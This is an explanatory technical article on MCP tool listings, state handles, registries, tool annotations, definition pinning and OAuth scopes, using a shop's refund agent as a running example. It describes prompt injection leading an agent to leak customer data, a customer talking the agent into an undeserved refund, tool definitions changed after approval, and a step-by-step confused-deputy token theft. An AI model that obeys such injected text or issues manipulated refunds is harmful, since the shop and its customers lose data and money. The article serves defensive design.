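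A tool's presence in the list can reflect what the caller's credential permits, but not how far the agent has got with its task. If `issue_refund` is listed, the shop's agent may hold the `refunds:write` scope, but filtering by credential is optional, and a server may show every tool to every caller. Either way, the listing doesn't mean that the agent has checked order 8812 for a dispute.

The new rule removed a weak safeguard that worked differently in every client. A model is unlikely to mistakenly call a tool it can't see, so showing `issue_refund` only after a successful check would keep the agent to the right order of steps. But the shop's agent may be answering forty customers at once with one credential, and a check on one customer's order would reveal the refund tool for the other thirty-nine. A client can also still call a hidden tool by a name it remembers or guesses.

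The rule restricts servers, so the shop can still filter the list itself before the model reads it. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a set-up at GitHub in which a gateway holds a list of the tools an agent may see. The shop could also give the agent a token without `refunds:write` at first, then one that includes it after a supervisor approves. The server could then show the refund tool in response to the new token. In both cases, someone other than the payment company keeps track of the task.

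### State handles

Servers still need a way to connect one call to the next. The recommended way is a state handle, an identifier that one tool returns and the model passes to another. In the specification's example, `create_basket` returns the identifier `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model includes it whenever it adds an item to that basket. The protocol itself does not define handles, so to the client the identifier is ordinary text in a result and later in a call.

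The payment company could use a handle to enforce the order of its steps. A tool called `check_order` would look for a dispute and return a `check_id`, which `issue_refund` would require. Both tools would be in the list from the start, but an agent that skipped the check would have no `check_id` to supply, so its refund call would fail.

For a server that requires callers to identify themselves, the specification calls a handle "a name, not a capability". In computer security, a capability grants access to whoever holds it. Handles end up in chat logs, instructions to subagents and copied text, so many people may come to know one without having any right to use it. Alexander compares them to the identifiers of Google documents, which appear in web addresses and browser histories while a separate list controls who can open the document. The server should therefore check the caller's authorization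 against the handle on every call, as the Agentic AI Foundation also advises server operators.

A server without authentication can't check who is making a request, so anyone who has a handle can use it. Alexander recommends making handles expire and generating them with at least 128 bits of randomness so that nobody can guess them. The old session identifiers already carried some of this risk, because MCP's Python library let anyone who had one reach the session without verifying that they were the user who had started it.

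Authorization checks catch a handle from another shop, but not a mix-up within the same shop. If the agent is handling two returns in one conversation, it could pass the first customer's `check_id` with the second customer's order. The caller is entitled to use both because they belong to the same shop. The server would also have to compare the check with the order number, and look again for a dispute that might have opened since the check. Alexander argues that current models already carry identifiers such as file paths and web addresses through conversations reliably, though he gives no measurements. He considers it harder when a host summarises a long conversation to shorten it, because the summary may omit the handle.

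### Finding a server before connecting

The client needs the server's address before it can exchange any of these messages. A person usually supplies it, but two projects under MCP aim to make servers easier to find.

The MCP Registry is a public database of information about MCP servers, with an interface for clients and other catalogues to search it. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* lists Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft among the registry's backers. The registry opened as a preview in September 2025. Its documentation still calls it a preview and warns that its data may be reset.

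The registry checks server names. A publisher that wants to list a server under a domain must prove that it controls the domain by using DNS records, which connect domain names to machines. Publishers can also identify themselves through GitHub. If the entry points to a software package on npm, a large public collection of JavaScript code, the package must contain the same server name to tie it to the entry, according to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*.

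These checks make a registry name better evidence than `serverInfo`, which anyone can fill in freely. They don't establish that the software is safe or that its tools do what their descriptions claim. Someone who bought a domain resembling the payment company's could also pass the checks. The registry's rules prohibit impersonation and malicious code, but enforcement comes after an entry is published. At launch, Model Context Protocol (2025) described a process in which users report bad entries and maintainers remove them, and it offered no warranties.

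A Server Card is a small file that a server's owner publishes so that clients can learn about the server without connecting to it. *MCP Server Cards* (Tiwari, 2026) lists its contents as the server's identity, documentation links, connection addresses and supported protocol versions. The card deliberately leaves out the tools because, Tiwari explains, they change at run time. The rule about authorization is another reason to leave them out, since one public file can't be right for all callers if different callers may receive different lists.

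The Server Card format took longer than planned. Model Context Protocol's *Server Card Charter* set a target of early April 2026 for the proposal, but in August *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) still described the work as continuing. Lumar's *MCP server card*, documentation for a service that checks whether websites are ready for agents, dates the proposal's final acceptance to 6 October 2026 and the start of its beta stage to 27 October. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* lists Server Cards among its official extension repositories. A beta extension can still change in ways that break existing software, and it needs two independent implementations that work together before it can become stable. Lumar knows of no independent measurement of how many sites publish a card.

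Lumar presents the card as the way for an agent to find a site's MCP server without being told about it. The accepted format only partly supports this. It reserves a place for the card directly under the server's address, at `<mcp-url>/server-card`, so a client that looks there must already have the address. Publishers may put the card elsewhere, but then something has to link to it. An earlier draft used a fixed location that a client could work out from the domain name alone. Locations of that kind were considered for the final version, but it doesn't recommend one.

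A card proves little more than that someone who controls a web address published a description there. A client can use the card to decide whether a connection is technically possible, but it must then send `tools/list` with its own credential to find out whether there is a refund tool.

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google introduced in 2025 for agents that pass work to one another, has a similar file called an Agent Card. The card describes an agent and its skills, the kinds of task it offers to take on. If the payment company ran its own agent, the card might list "resolve a payment problem" as a skill, and the shop's agent could hand over the whole problem instead of calling a refund operation. The card is still the company's own description of its agent, and it doesn't specify which tools the agent would use or whether it would apply the shop's limits.

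A separate project, AI Card, has proposed a common format for both protocols, with a catalogue of cards at a fixed location on each domain, so a client could start with only the company's domain name. Its early design lets an entry include details such as a server's MCP tools, which Server Cards omit. A tool list in such a catalogue would be the same for every client, whatever scopes the client's token carried.

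## How far a tool's description of itself can be trusted

The tool list a client fetches contains only what the server's owner wrote about the tools. Besides descriptions and schemas, the owner can include annotations, which are MCP's optional hints about how a tool behaves. Annotations cover some of an operation's effects, which OpenAPI has no field for. Hosts can use these hints to decide when to ask a person before calling a tool, so a false hint can lead a host to make a call without asking when it should have asked.

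### The four hints and their defaults

MCP has had four behavioural hints since its specification of March 2025. Each is true or false, and the specification sets the value a client should assume when the owner leaves one out. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, matches each hint with a decision a client can make:

| Hint | What it describes | Value if omitted | What a client can do |
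|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | false | Skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something, as opposed to adding something | true | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | false | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside parties or systems | true | Check the output for untrusted content if true |

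The shop's `issue_refund` tool has no annotations yet, so its client must assume that the tool changes something, that the change may be destructive, that a repeated call may do more harm, and that the tool reaches outside systems. A client that acts on these assumptions asks before each refund and doesn't retry after a timeout, as the shop would want. But the same assumptions apply to an unannotated tool that only looks up an order, so the shop's staff would have to approve every lookup too.

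If the payment company fills in the hints, two of them are easy. `readOnlyHint` is false because a refund changes something, and `idempotentHint` is false because repeating the call could send a second $150. The value of `openWorldHint` depends on what counts as "external", which the post notes might mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine. The payment company's engineers may consider their system closed, while the shop considers it external.

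The right value for `destructiveHint` is even less clear. The post advises server authors to set it to false for additive operations, and a refund adds a payment. An honest provider could follow that advice and so tell every client that no warning is needed before money leaves the shop's account. Omitting the field would be safer for the shop.

### The dispute over hints that clients can't verify

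While the original proposal was under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's two creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered how a client would use a flag it knew to be untrustworthy. Basil Hosmer, who also took part in the review, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title.

The defaults make their objection stronger. All four are already the most cautious values, so a hint can only make a client that follows the defaults less careful. Setting `destructiveHint: true` on the refund tool changes nothing for such a client, because it would have treated the tool as destructive anyway. Only reassuring values change its behaviour, and a dishonest server has a reason to fake those.

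Not every client follows the defaults. If a client normally runs unannotated tools without asking the user, a destructive hint could make it ask first. The client can safely act on that hint even when it comes from an untrusted server, since the worst result is an unnecessary question.

As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint, requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them. According to the March post, most clients treat every installed server as trusted. If the shop's client does this, it will treat all of the payment server's hints as trusted once it connects.

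Hosmer's view still appears in the documentation of MCP's Java library. Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations* warns that even a title may not describe a tool faithfully, and that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers. The March post, however, says the worst outcome of an inaccurate title is a bad display name. That seems to understate the risk if an approval prompt shows the title, because a supervisor might approve a refund labelled "Look up an order".

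### What hints can and cannot do

The post describes several uses for hints. A client could approve a read-only tool automatically and ask before running a destructive one. A company could base its rules on annotations from its own internal servers, but treat annotations from servers found on the internet as information only. A policy engine, which applies written rules to allow, refuse or hold calls, could consider hints along with other evidence. Hints could also help people understand their tools, but the post reports that no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts.

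The post calls confirmation prompts the most common use of annotations. Later evidence suggests that even this use is rare among open-source hosts. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced how 41 open-source applications and agent toolkits handle an ordinary MCP call under default settings:

- 32 had no approval step.
- 7 asked before ordinary calls.
- 1 let a language model decide.
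- 1, OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, decided from the annotations.

Marking a tool as destructive changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts. Some asked for approval with or without the hint, and the others ignored it. Annotations do have some effect elsewhere. The code editor VS Code, for example, skips its approval prompt for tools marked read-only. The 41 also exclude closed-source products such as Claude Desktop and Cursor. Still, the payment company can't assume that a destructive hint will lead anyone to check a refund.

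Codex CLI also shows how reasonable hints can remove a check. It requires approval before a call unless the tool is marked non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world. Suppose the payment company decides that refunds are additive, and so non-destructive, and that its payment system is a closed world. Both readings are defensible, but together they would let Codex CLI issue refunds without approval.

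The hints would have other limits even if every host used them. A language model can mistake instructions in an email or a web page for instructions from its user, a problem known as prompt injection. An annotation is a fixed label on a tool, so it doesn't help the model tell the two kinds of instructions apart. A tool marked read-only can also still delete files, because the hint doesn't restrict what the server does. For anyone who needs a guarantee, the post recommends network controls or a sandbox (a restricted environment for running software).

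The post sums up this difference as one between hints and contracts: "Hints inform decisions; contracts enforce them." It argues that a proposed annotation belongs in the authorization system or the software that runs the tool if it is valuable only when true. `readOnlyHint` is a borderline case by this test. Its main use is to let a client skip a confirmation, but according to the post, a client can't act on the hint if it comes from an untrusted server. The hint is therefore useful for this purpose only when the client has some other reason to trust the server.

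### Why risk belongs to the combination of tools

Annotations describe one tool at a time, but some dangers appear only when an agent has several. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- The agent can read private data.
- It reads content that an attacker may have written.
- It can send information to the outside world.

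An agent that meets all three conditions can come across hidden instructions in a message, look up private data and send it to the attacker. The shop's agent could easily meet them, because it reads messages from strangers, looks up addresses and order histories in a customer database, and replies by email. This risk could exist even if every annotation on those tools were accurate. The database and the email service may come from different vendors, and neither can know what else the shop has connected.

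The host, by contrast, has the full list of tools. The March post quotes a commenter on Willison's newsletter who suggested that the host treat a session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted content, and from then on block any action that could send data out, or hold it for approval. This would suit an agent that mostly works on internal files and occasionally opens a web page. But the shop's agent starts every conversation by reading a customer's message, so a supervisor would have to approve every reply. A more practical rule might let the agent reply freely to the customer it is serving, provided it can look up only that customer's records.

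The current hints give a host only part of the information it needs for such rules. `openWorldHint` marks a tool that deals with outside parties, but it has the same value for a tool that reads a news site and one that sends email. No hint marks tools that read private data.

Willison's conditions concern data theft, and a set of tools that avoids them may still be dangerous in other ways. If the agent has the refund tool, a customer could talk it into paying an undeserved refund just by sending it a message, without any private data leaving the shop.

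### The state of the proposed annotations

Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March 2026. One, by staff at GitHub and OpenAI, would describe how trustworthy and how sensitive data is, which could help a host notice when a session meets all three of Willison's conditions. Another would add a broad set of annotations for company rules and user interfaces. The other three would add one hint each, `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`.

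The project set up an interest group to consider such proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, lists four drafts for discussion: the two broader proposals from March, a way to declare a tool's preferences about models, and a preflight check, which is a request the client would make before the call itself. A preflight check could help with a tool that both views and cancels orders, because a fixed hint has to cover both actions. The answer would still come from the server's owner, so it would require the same trust as a fixed hint.

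None of these made it into the July specification, whose list of changes includes no new annotations. The interest group can only make recommendations, and Model Context Protocol's *SEP guidelines* require a working group or the core maintainers to sponsor a proposal before it enters the formal process. Commenting on an early draft of the broad proposal, Jonathan Hefner, one of the maintainers, asked how a client would behave differently when it received these annotations. Most hosts do little with the hints they already have, so more hints alone may not change much.

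A company that runs both the server and the client can put its own labels in a tool's `_meta` field and write its client to act on them. Clients from other vendors won't be able to interpret the labels.

### How many tools have annotations, and how many are accurate

Estimates of how many tools have annotations vary widely, mostly because researchers looked at different tools. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected tool lists from every remote server in the official MCP registry that responded in July 2026. Of the 98,291 tools, 74.0% had at least one of the four hints. But one publisher accounted for 45.0% of the tools and had filled in all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, 52.8% of tools had at least one hint.

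Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, instead drew a random sample of 400 servers that people install on their own machines and tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials. Only 195 started, and 41.2% of their 2,766 tools had annotations. Owners annotated either every tool on a server or none. The share of annotated tools was 58.5% in a hand-picked set of well-known servers, so studies of popular servers probably overstate how common annotations are across the ecosystem.

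The lowest figure comes from *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), which found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools, or 17.5%. A client that connects to an arbitrary server therefore can't count on finding annotations and should be ready to apply the defaults.

A hint can also be present without being useful. Trofimov and Novikov found `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of tools, but most of those tools were marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. It gave usable information for 12.9% of all tools.

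None of these studies checked whether the hints were true, though Yao and colleagues came closest. They took 269 tools that could delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, and paired each with 25 applications. Under default settings, calls would run without enforced human approval in 60.7% of pairs. If every application asked for approval unless the tool's annotations marked it as read-only or non-destructive, the share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve risky tools that their owners had marked as safe and whose servers didn't ask for confirmation either.

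That 5.4% may count some differences of definition as errors. Yao and colleagues count moving money as destructive, but MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, so the payment company could disagree. Their sample also came from tools that a program had flagged as possibly destructive. When they added risky tools that the program had missed, the figure for all 41 hosts rose to at least 10.6%.

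Asking by default would also produce many unnecessary questions. Among flagged tools that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which an application asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Accurate annotations would lower that share, so owners of harmless tools have a good reason to provide them.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared 19,200 descriptions with the code behind them and found a mismatch in 9.93%. They used a language model to check each pair for agreement, then for disagreement, and to resolve any conflict between its two answers. The percentage therefore includes any mistakes the model made.

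Most of the mismatches concerned what a tool does, and overclaiming was especially common. A tool might be described as searching local and cloud files but search only the local ones. Others had side effects that the description left out. In one illustration, a weather tool also stores the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Shi and colleagues note that such gaps can arise without ill intent, for instance when a programmer changes the code and forgets to update the description. The payment company's undocumented switch from dollars to cents would be this kind of mistake.

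### What separates a definition from a contract

Pelov (2026), in *Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces*, asks what a tool definition would need before software could rely on it without a language model to interpret it. He deliberately proposes no mechanism in the paper, which is an Internet-Draft like Gaikwad's. He defines a contract as a declaration that also has a stable identity, a defined way to tell whether the tool conforms to it, and defined consequences if it doesn't. He finds that MCP falls short of this in four ways. Owners can't signal that a definition is complete, nobody independent certifies that a tool conforms to its definition, nothing ties an approval to the definition that was approved, and errors have no schema.

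Completeness matters because MCP accepts very loose definitions. A tool may have no output schema and an input schema that allows any object. The refund tool is stricter, since it rejects undefined inputs and specifies its results. But the payment company has no way to declare that the definition includes everything a caller needs to know. If a definition lists no side effects, a client can't tell whether there are none or the owner left them out.

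Pelov goes a little too far in concluding that a policy engine must assume the loose case for every tool, and so needs a model's judgement even for predictable operations. The shop can write a program that reads `amount` in each refund call and holds anything over $200, with no model involved. But the program can't verify that `amount` still means dollars, or that the call does nothing besides paying a refund. Many tools give a program less information than this, as only 234 of the 1,856 tools in the study of security-aware descriptions had an output schema.

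The company that writes the schema also runs the tool, so it certifies its own conformance. When the client checks results against the output schema, it tests only their form. If the server refunded $1.50 instead of $150 but returned a refund number and the status `paid`, the result would pass, and the shop would learn about the error from its bank statement or the customer.

Errors have even less structure. MCP has no standard field for a stable error code, whether a retry is safe, or whether part of the operation has already happened. If the refund tool returns "The request could not be completed", the agent can't tell from that message whether the money has moved.

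Trofimov and Novikov work out what can go wrong when a client doesn't know whether a call took effect. Applied to the refund, the agent has three ways to act on a guess, and each can fail:

- It repeats the call, and the customer receives two refunds.
- It treats the refund as paid, and the customer receives nothing.
- It tries to reverse the refund, and the customer has to pay for a refund that never arrived.

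Waiting avoids all three but leaves the customer without an answer. A way to look up the outcome would solve the problem, as would the idempotency key that Gaikwad recommends. `idempotentHint` can only indicate that repeating a call is safe. It doesn't supply a key, and no annotation identifies an operation for checking the outcome. The payment company can offer both in its own way, but a client then has to support an arrangement that may differ from every other provider's.

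### How an approved tool can change

An approval is not linked to a tool's definition. For example, suppose the shop's host requires a reviewer to approve each tool once and stores the approval under the tool's name. The shop also runs the program that holds refunds over $200.

1. On Monday the reviewer reads the definition of `issue_refund`. It requires an order number and an amount. She approves it, knowing that the shop's program can read the amount in every call.
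2. On Wednesday the payment company makes the amount optional, because other shops have asked for a quicker way to refund whole orders. The new description explains that a call without an amount refunds the full balance.
3. The client's copy of the tool list expires. The client fetches the new list, and the host puts the new description in front of the model.
4. A customer complains about one broken lamp in a $600 order. The model calls `issue_refund` with the order number and no amount.
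5. The host finds Monday's approval for `issue_refund`. The shop's program finds no amount over $200. Both let the call through.
6. The payment server checks the call against Wednesday's schema, finds it valid and refunds $600.

Nobody lied, and the server followed the protocol. A shorter lifetime for the tool list would have made matters worse, because the model would have received the new definition sooner while Monday's approval stayed in force. Software engineers call this problem a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, where a program relies on an old check to use something that has since changed.

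A malicious owner can offer a harmless tool until people approve it and then change what it does. According to *ETDI* (2025), this works because clients typically don't check the full definition again before each call, and if the name and version stay the same, nothing triggers a new request for approval. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, adds that current clients don't alert users when a definition changes.

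Pelov used the November 2025 version of the specification. The changelog for the July 2026 version does not mention version numbers or digests for tool definitions, or a schema for tool errors.

### Pinning and signing definitions

The usual remedy is to attach the approval to the content of the definition instead of its name. A digest makes this practical. It is a short value that software computes from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different value. The shop could store its approval like this:

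```json
{
  "server": "https://mcp.payments.example",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "definition_digest": "sha-256:9f2c41...",
  "approved_by": "reviewer@shop.example",
  "approved_on": "2026-11-02"
}
```

The digest should cover the name, description, schemas and annotations, since any of them can affect a call. The same JSON data can have its fields in a different order, so the software has to put the definition into a standard form before computing the digest. Pelov suggests RFC 8785, which defines one.

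The digest lets the client detect on Wednesday that the definition has changed since Monday's approval. The host then withholds the tool until the reviewer has read the new version. She can approve it, or first change the shop's program to reject any refund request without an amount.

If only the client checks, its copy of the definition may match the approved one but already be out of date. To catch this, the call would have to include the digest, and the server would have to reject the call if the digest didn't match its current definition. MCP has no standard field for this, so the shop and the payment company would have to arrange it between themselves.

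Pelov reports a prototype that pins contracts by digest, checks both inputs and results, and blocks calls when a contract has changed. He offers it as proof that such a system can be built from existing components, but publishes no measurements of how well it works.

Pinning also creates work. If the payment company corrects a spelling mistake, the digest changes and refunds stop until someone reviews the correction. How often this would happen depends on the server. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers for about 89 days and found that only 8.6% rewrote their descriptions in that time. But the most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes. If a shop depends on one of those servers, its reviewer may start approving changes without reading them.

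A digital signature lets a client verify who published a definition and that nobody has altered it since. This would protect the shop if a gateway between it and the payment company tampered with the tool list. It would not have helped on Wednesday, because the payment company could have validly signed the new definition too. The shop still needs the digest to check whether its reviewer has approved the definition.

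Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, recommend signing packages or tool definitions where feasible. They note that npm and PyPI, its counterpart for Python, adopted stronger signing and publisher checks after people had used them to spread malicious packages. MCP's registry may do the same, but signing a package covers only software that users install. The shop doesn't install a package from the payment company, which runs the server on its own machines.

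### What a true and pinned description leaves open

A digest covers a tool's definition but not the code behind it. An owner can therefore change what the tool does while its interface stays the same, which *MCP-38* lists as a threat. This can also happen by accident, as in the forgotten switch to cents, where the definition didn't change and its digest would still match.

Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter, and they can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code inside it. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) promotes cMCP, an open-source project whose gateway uses these features to check tool calls against a written policy and produce signed records of its decisions. An outsider can then verify which policy the gateway applied without trusting its operator.

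These records don't yet cover the tool server. Siddique leaves that for later work and acknowledges other limits. An attestation doesn't prove that the policy is the right one, and researchers have extracted the signing keys from current processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. If attestation covered the payment server, the shop could verify that the company was running a particular version of its code, but someone would still have to read that code to find out whether it paid in dollars or cents.

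Pelov acknowledges that a complete contract would only let software check whether a call and its result have the agreed form. It would not control harmful text inside a valid result or what the model does next.

A tool's definition is the same text for every customer, even when it is complete, accurate and pinned. It therefore can't show the agent that a $150 refund would break the shop's $500 limit for a customer who has already received $400 in the past 30 days.

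## What an access token permits

An access token is a credential that, unlike a tool's definition, belongs to one caller. The client attaches it to each request, and the server uses it to decide whether the caller has permission. MCP takes its rules for tokens from OAuth, the standard that also lets someone connect a calendar app to an email account without giving the app their password. In OAuth, an authorization server handles the login and issues the tokens. Either the company that runs the MCP server or another company can run the authorization server.

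Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, and its rules cover only servers that clients reach over HTTP. A server that runs on the user's machine should read its credentials from that machine's environment instead.

### From the first refusal to an accepted call

Suppose a manager at the shop connects the agent to the payment company's MCP server. The client has only the server's address, and the rest goes as follows:

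1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with a 401 error that gives the address of a metadata file and, ideally, the scopes the request needs.
2. The client fetches the file, which names the authorization server.
3. The client fetches the authorization server's own metadata and identifies itself with a client ID.
4. The client opens the login page in the manager's browser. Its request lists the scopes it wants and, in a field called `resource`, the MCP server where it will use the token.
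5. The manager logs in and approves. The authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a one-time code.
6. The client exchanges the code for an access token.
7. The client repeats its original request with the token, and the server accepts it.

The client ID in step 3 can be arranged in advance. Otherwise, the specification's preferred ID is a web address where the authorization server can fetch a file describing the client. An older method, dynamic client registration, lets any program register itself by sending a request. The July release deprecated this method, but it still works.

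Two checks protect the one-time code. In the first, called PKCE, the client sends a digest of a new secret in step 4 and the secret itself in step 6, so someone who intercepts the code can't use it. The second, new in the July release, guards against an attacker who runs one of the many authorization servers a client may use. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* explains that such an attacker might get the client to send them a code from an honest authorization server. PKCE fails here because the client would send the secret along with the code. The client must therefore compare the issuer named in the response with the one it recorded before opening the browser. Authorization servers should include their name in the response, but the specification doesn't yet require it.

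### What the token contains

The authorization server chooses the token's format. A common choice is a signed piece of JSON, and the payment company's token might include these fields:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.payments.example",
  "aud": "https://mcp.payments.example",
  "sub": "manager-417",
  "client_id": "https://agent.shop.example/client.json",
  "scope": "orders:read refunds:write",
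  "iat": 1793613600,
  "exp": 1793617200
}
```

The token identifies its issuer, the server it is for, the person who approved it, the client and the scopes. The last two lines are times in seconds that make this token valid for one hour.

The `aud` (audience) field ties the token to one server, and an MCP server must reject any token meant for another. Suppose the shop's agent also uses the gift-card company's server, which relies on the same authorization server as the payment server and has its own `refunds:write` scope. If the payment server skipped the audience check, the gift-card company could take the token the agent had sent it and issue refunds from the shop's payment account. The check depends on the `resource` field, which the client must always send but some authorization servers don't support.

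### When a scope is missing

Now suppose the manager had approved only `orders:read`. The agent can look up order 8812, but when it calls `issue_refund`, the server should respond like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
    scope="refunds:write"
```

The client can then send the manager back to the browser to approve a token with more scopes, and repeat the call. The specification calls this step-up authorization. The client should request its old scopes together with the new one, because the server may list only the scopes the current call needs. If the client requested `refunds:write` alone, it might no longer be able to look up orders.

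Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with a small set of low-risk scopes and adding others later. But if the server's first 401 error names no scopes, the client falls back on requesting every scope in the server's metadata file. If a payment company lists all its scopes there, an agent that only needs to read orders could receive a token that also lets it issue refunds. A thief who copied that token from a log could issue refunds too.

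Starting with few scopes also helps less over time. The step-up procedure adds scopes but has no step for removing them, so an agent that needed `refunds:write` for one customer may still have it when serving later customers.

WorkOS, which sells login software, warns that the term "step-up" is misleading. In its example, a user grants a broad `admin:write` scope when connecting a server. Three hours later the agent calls `delete_production_database`. The token already has the scope it needs, so step-up authorization doesn't apply. An MCP server can answer a call by asking for the user's confirmation, so WorkOS slightly overstates the problem when it says servers have no standard way to insist that a person first confirm they are still there. But the reply comes through the client, so it doesn't prove that the person has logged in again.

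### What `refunds:write` leaves out

The scope `refunds:write` means that the caller may use the refund operation. It is a label with no room for the details of a particular refund:

| Fact about the refund | Can a scope express it? |
|---|---|
| Amount | Only in fixed bands, such as a separate scope for refunds over $200 |
| Customer | Only with a separate scope for each customer |
| Refunds in the past 30 days | No, because the total changes with every refund |
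| Purpose | No, because the scope is the same whatever the reason |
| Task | No, because the agent uses one token for all its conversations |

The specification lets a server determine which scopes a call needs based on its arguments, so a server can require different scopes for different amount ranges. The payment server could accept a $150 refund with `refunds:write` and require `refunds:large` for a $300 refund. But these ranges, like a maximum in the schema, would be the same for every shop.

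Even the payment company can't decide from a scope alone whether to allow a refund. *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes without further server-side checks as a common mistake. If the payment server checked only for `refunds:write`, an agent from any other shop could refund order 8812. The server also has to check that the order belongs to the shop the token represents.

The same list includes changing what a scope means without giving it a new version. The payment company might extend `refunds:write` to cover payments to bank accounts the customer hasn't used before. Every token with that scope would then permit more than the manager approved, as with the tool whose definition changed after the reviewer read it.

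### Whether a tool list can state the scopes

The payment company's OpenAPI document lists `refunds:write` as the scope required for the refund operation. MCP's standard tool definition has no field for scopes, so the conversion drops it, and the client may learn that it needs the scope only when a call fails. An agent with 150 tools could be refused many times, and each refusal could send a person back to the browser to approve more access.

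If the tool list included scopes, the client could request all the scopes a task needs at once. But the scopes a call requires can depend on its arguments. If refunds over $200 need an extra scope, for example, the required scopes depend on the amount the model chooses, so the server would still have to decide which scopes are needed at the time of the call.

*feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) proposes a more modest change, adding scope checks to an official MCP library. The server's developer would declare the scopes for each tool, and the library would compare them with the token before running the tool. Developers would not have to write the check and the 403 response, but the client would still get the refusal only after making the call.

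Servers can also hide the tools that a token doesn't cover, which makes step-up authorization harder. In *Exposing OpenAPI operations as authorized MCP tools with agentgateway and Keycloak*, Tabata and Okai (2026) put a gateway in front of two small APIs, one for users and one for pets. The gateway checked the scopes in the token and the role of the person logged in. A clerk who requested all four scopes saw only the two pet tools, because his role didn't extend to user records. The owner, whose role allowed every tool, logged in without requesting any of the scopes and saw no tools. When his client called the tool for creating a user anyway, the gateway returned "Unknown tool".

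The gateway correctly blocked the call, but its error didn't include the missing scope, so the client couldn't request it. A server that hides tools this way needs to give clients the scopes by some other means.

### Approving a single refund

OAuth has a more detailed alternative to scopes. RFC 9396, an IETF standard from 2023 called Rich Authorization Requests, lets a client describe the permission it wants as structured data. A request to refund one order might look like this:

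```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "refund",
      "locations": ["https://mcp.payments.example"],
      "actions": ["create"],
      "identifier": "8812",
      "max_amount": { "currency": "USD", "value": "150.00" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The standard defines the fields for location, action and identifier, while the payment company would define the `refund` type and its `max_amount` field. The company's authorization server could then prompt a supervisor to approve "a refund of up to $150 on order 8812", and the payment server would reject a call for a different order or a larger sum.

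This would cover the amount and, through the order, the customer. But every refund would need a new approval, from a person or from a program that applies the shop's rules. Unless the payment server kept count, the agent could also use the token more than once, for example to refund $150 twice on a $600 order before the token expired. Whoever approves the request must still look up the customer's earlier refunds.

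The MCP specification doesn't list RFC 9396 among the standards its authorization is based on. The shop and the payment company could agree to use it, but a general-purpose MCP client wouldn't have the information to fill in a `refund` request.

### The confused deputy

A permission check can also go wrong when a program that has permission acts for someone who doesn't. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy.

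For MCP, the problem typically involves a server that stands between clients and another company's API. Suppose a software vendor runs an MCP server that passes refund requests on to the payment company. The payment company gives the vendor one client ID, which covers all of the vendor's customers. The attack described in *Security Best Practices* would then work like this:

1. The shop's manager approves the vendor's access. The payment company stores a cookie in her browser so that it needn't ask again about that client ID.
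2. An attacker uses dynamic registration to sign up a client of his own with the vendor's server, and gives his own website as the return address.
3. He sends the manager a link that starts an authorization for his client.
4. She clicks it. The payment company finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
5. The vendor's server sends the one-time code to the attacker's website. He exchanges it for a token and can now issue refunds as the manager.

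PKCE doesn't stop the attacker, because he started the authorization himself and has the secret. The vendor's server must ask the manager to approve each new client before sending her to the payment company. Its consent page must show the client's name, the scopes requested and the return address, which gives her a chance to notice anything wrong.

The vendor's server also must not pass the client's token on to the payment company. If the payment company accepted tokens meant for the vendor's server, anyone who obtained one could call the payment company directly, bypassing the vendor's rate limits and logging. The payment company's records might also show the vendor's requests as coming from someone else, which would make a disputed refund harder to investigate. The specification therefore requires the vendor's server to get a separate token for the payment company's API.

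Such chains are common. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 servers that use OAuth and found that 81 connected to a further service this way.

The shop's agent can itself become a confused deputy when a customer talks it into issuing an undeserved refund. Audience checks and consent pages don't help, because the token is genuine and the right client is using it.

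### Letting a company approve access for its staff

In the standard procedure, each employee connects and approves each server, so a company with 200 employees and ten servers could need 2,000 approvals. Employees may also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake, and the security team has no central record of who approved what.

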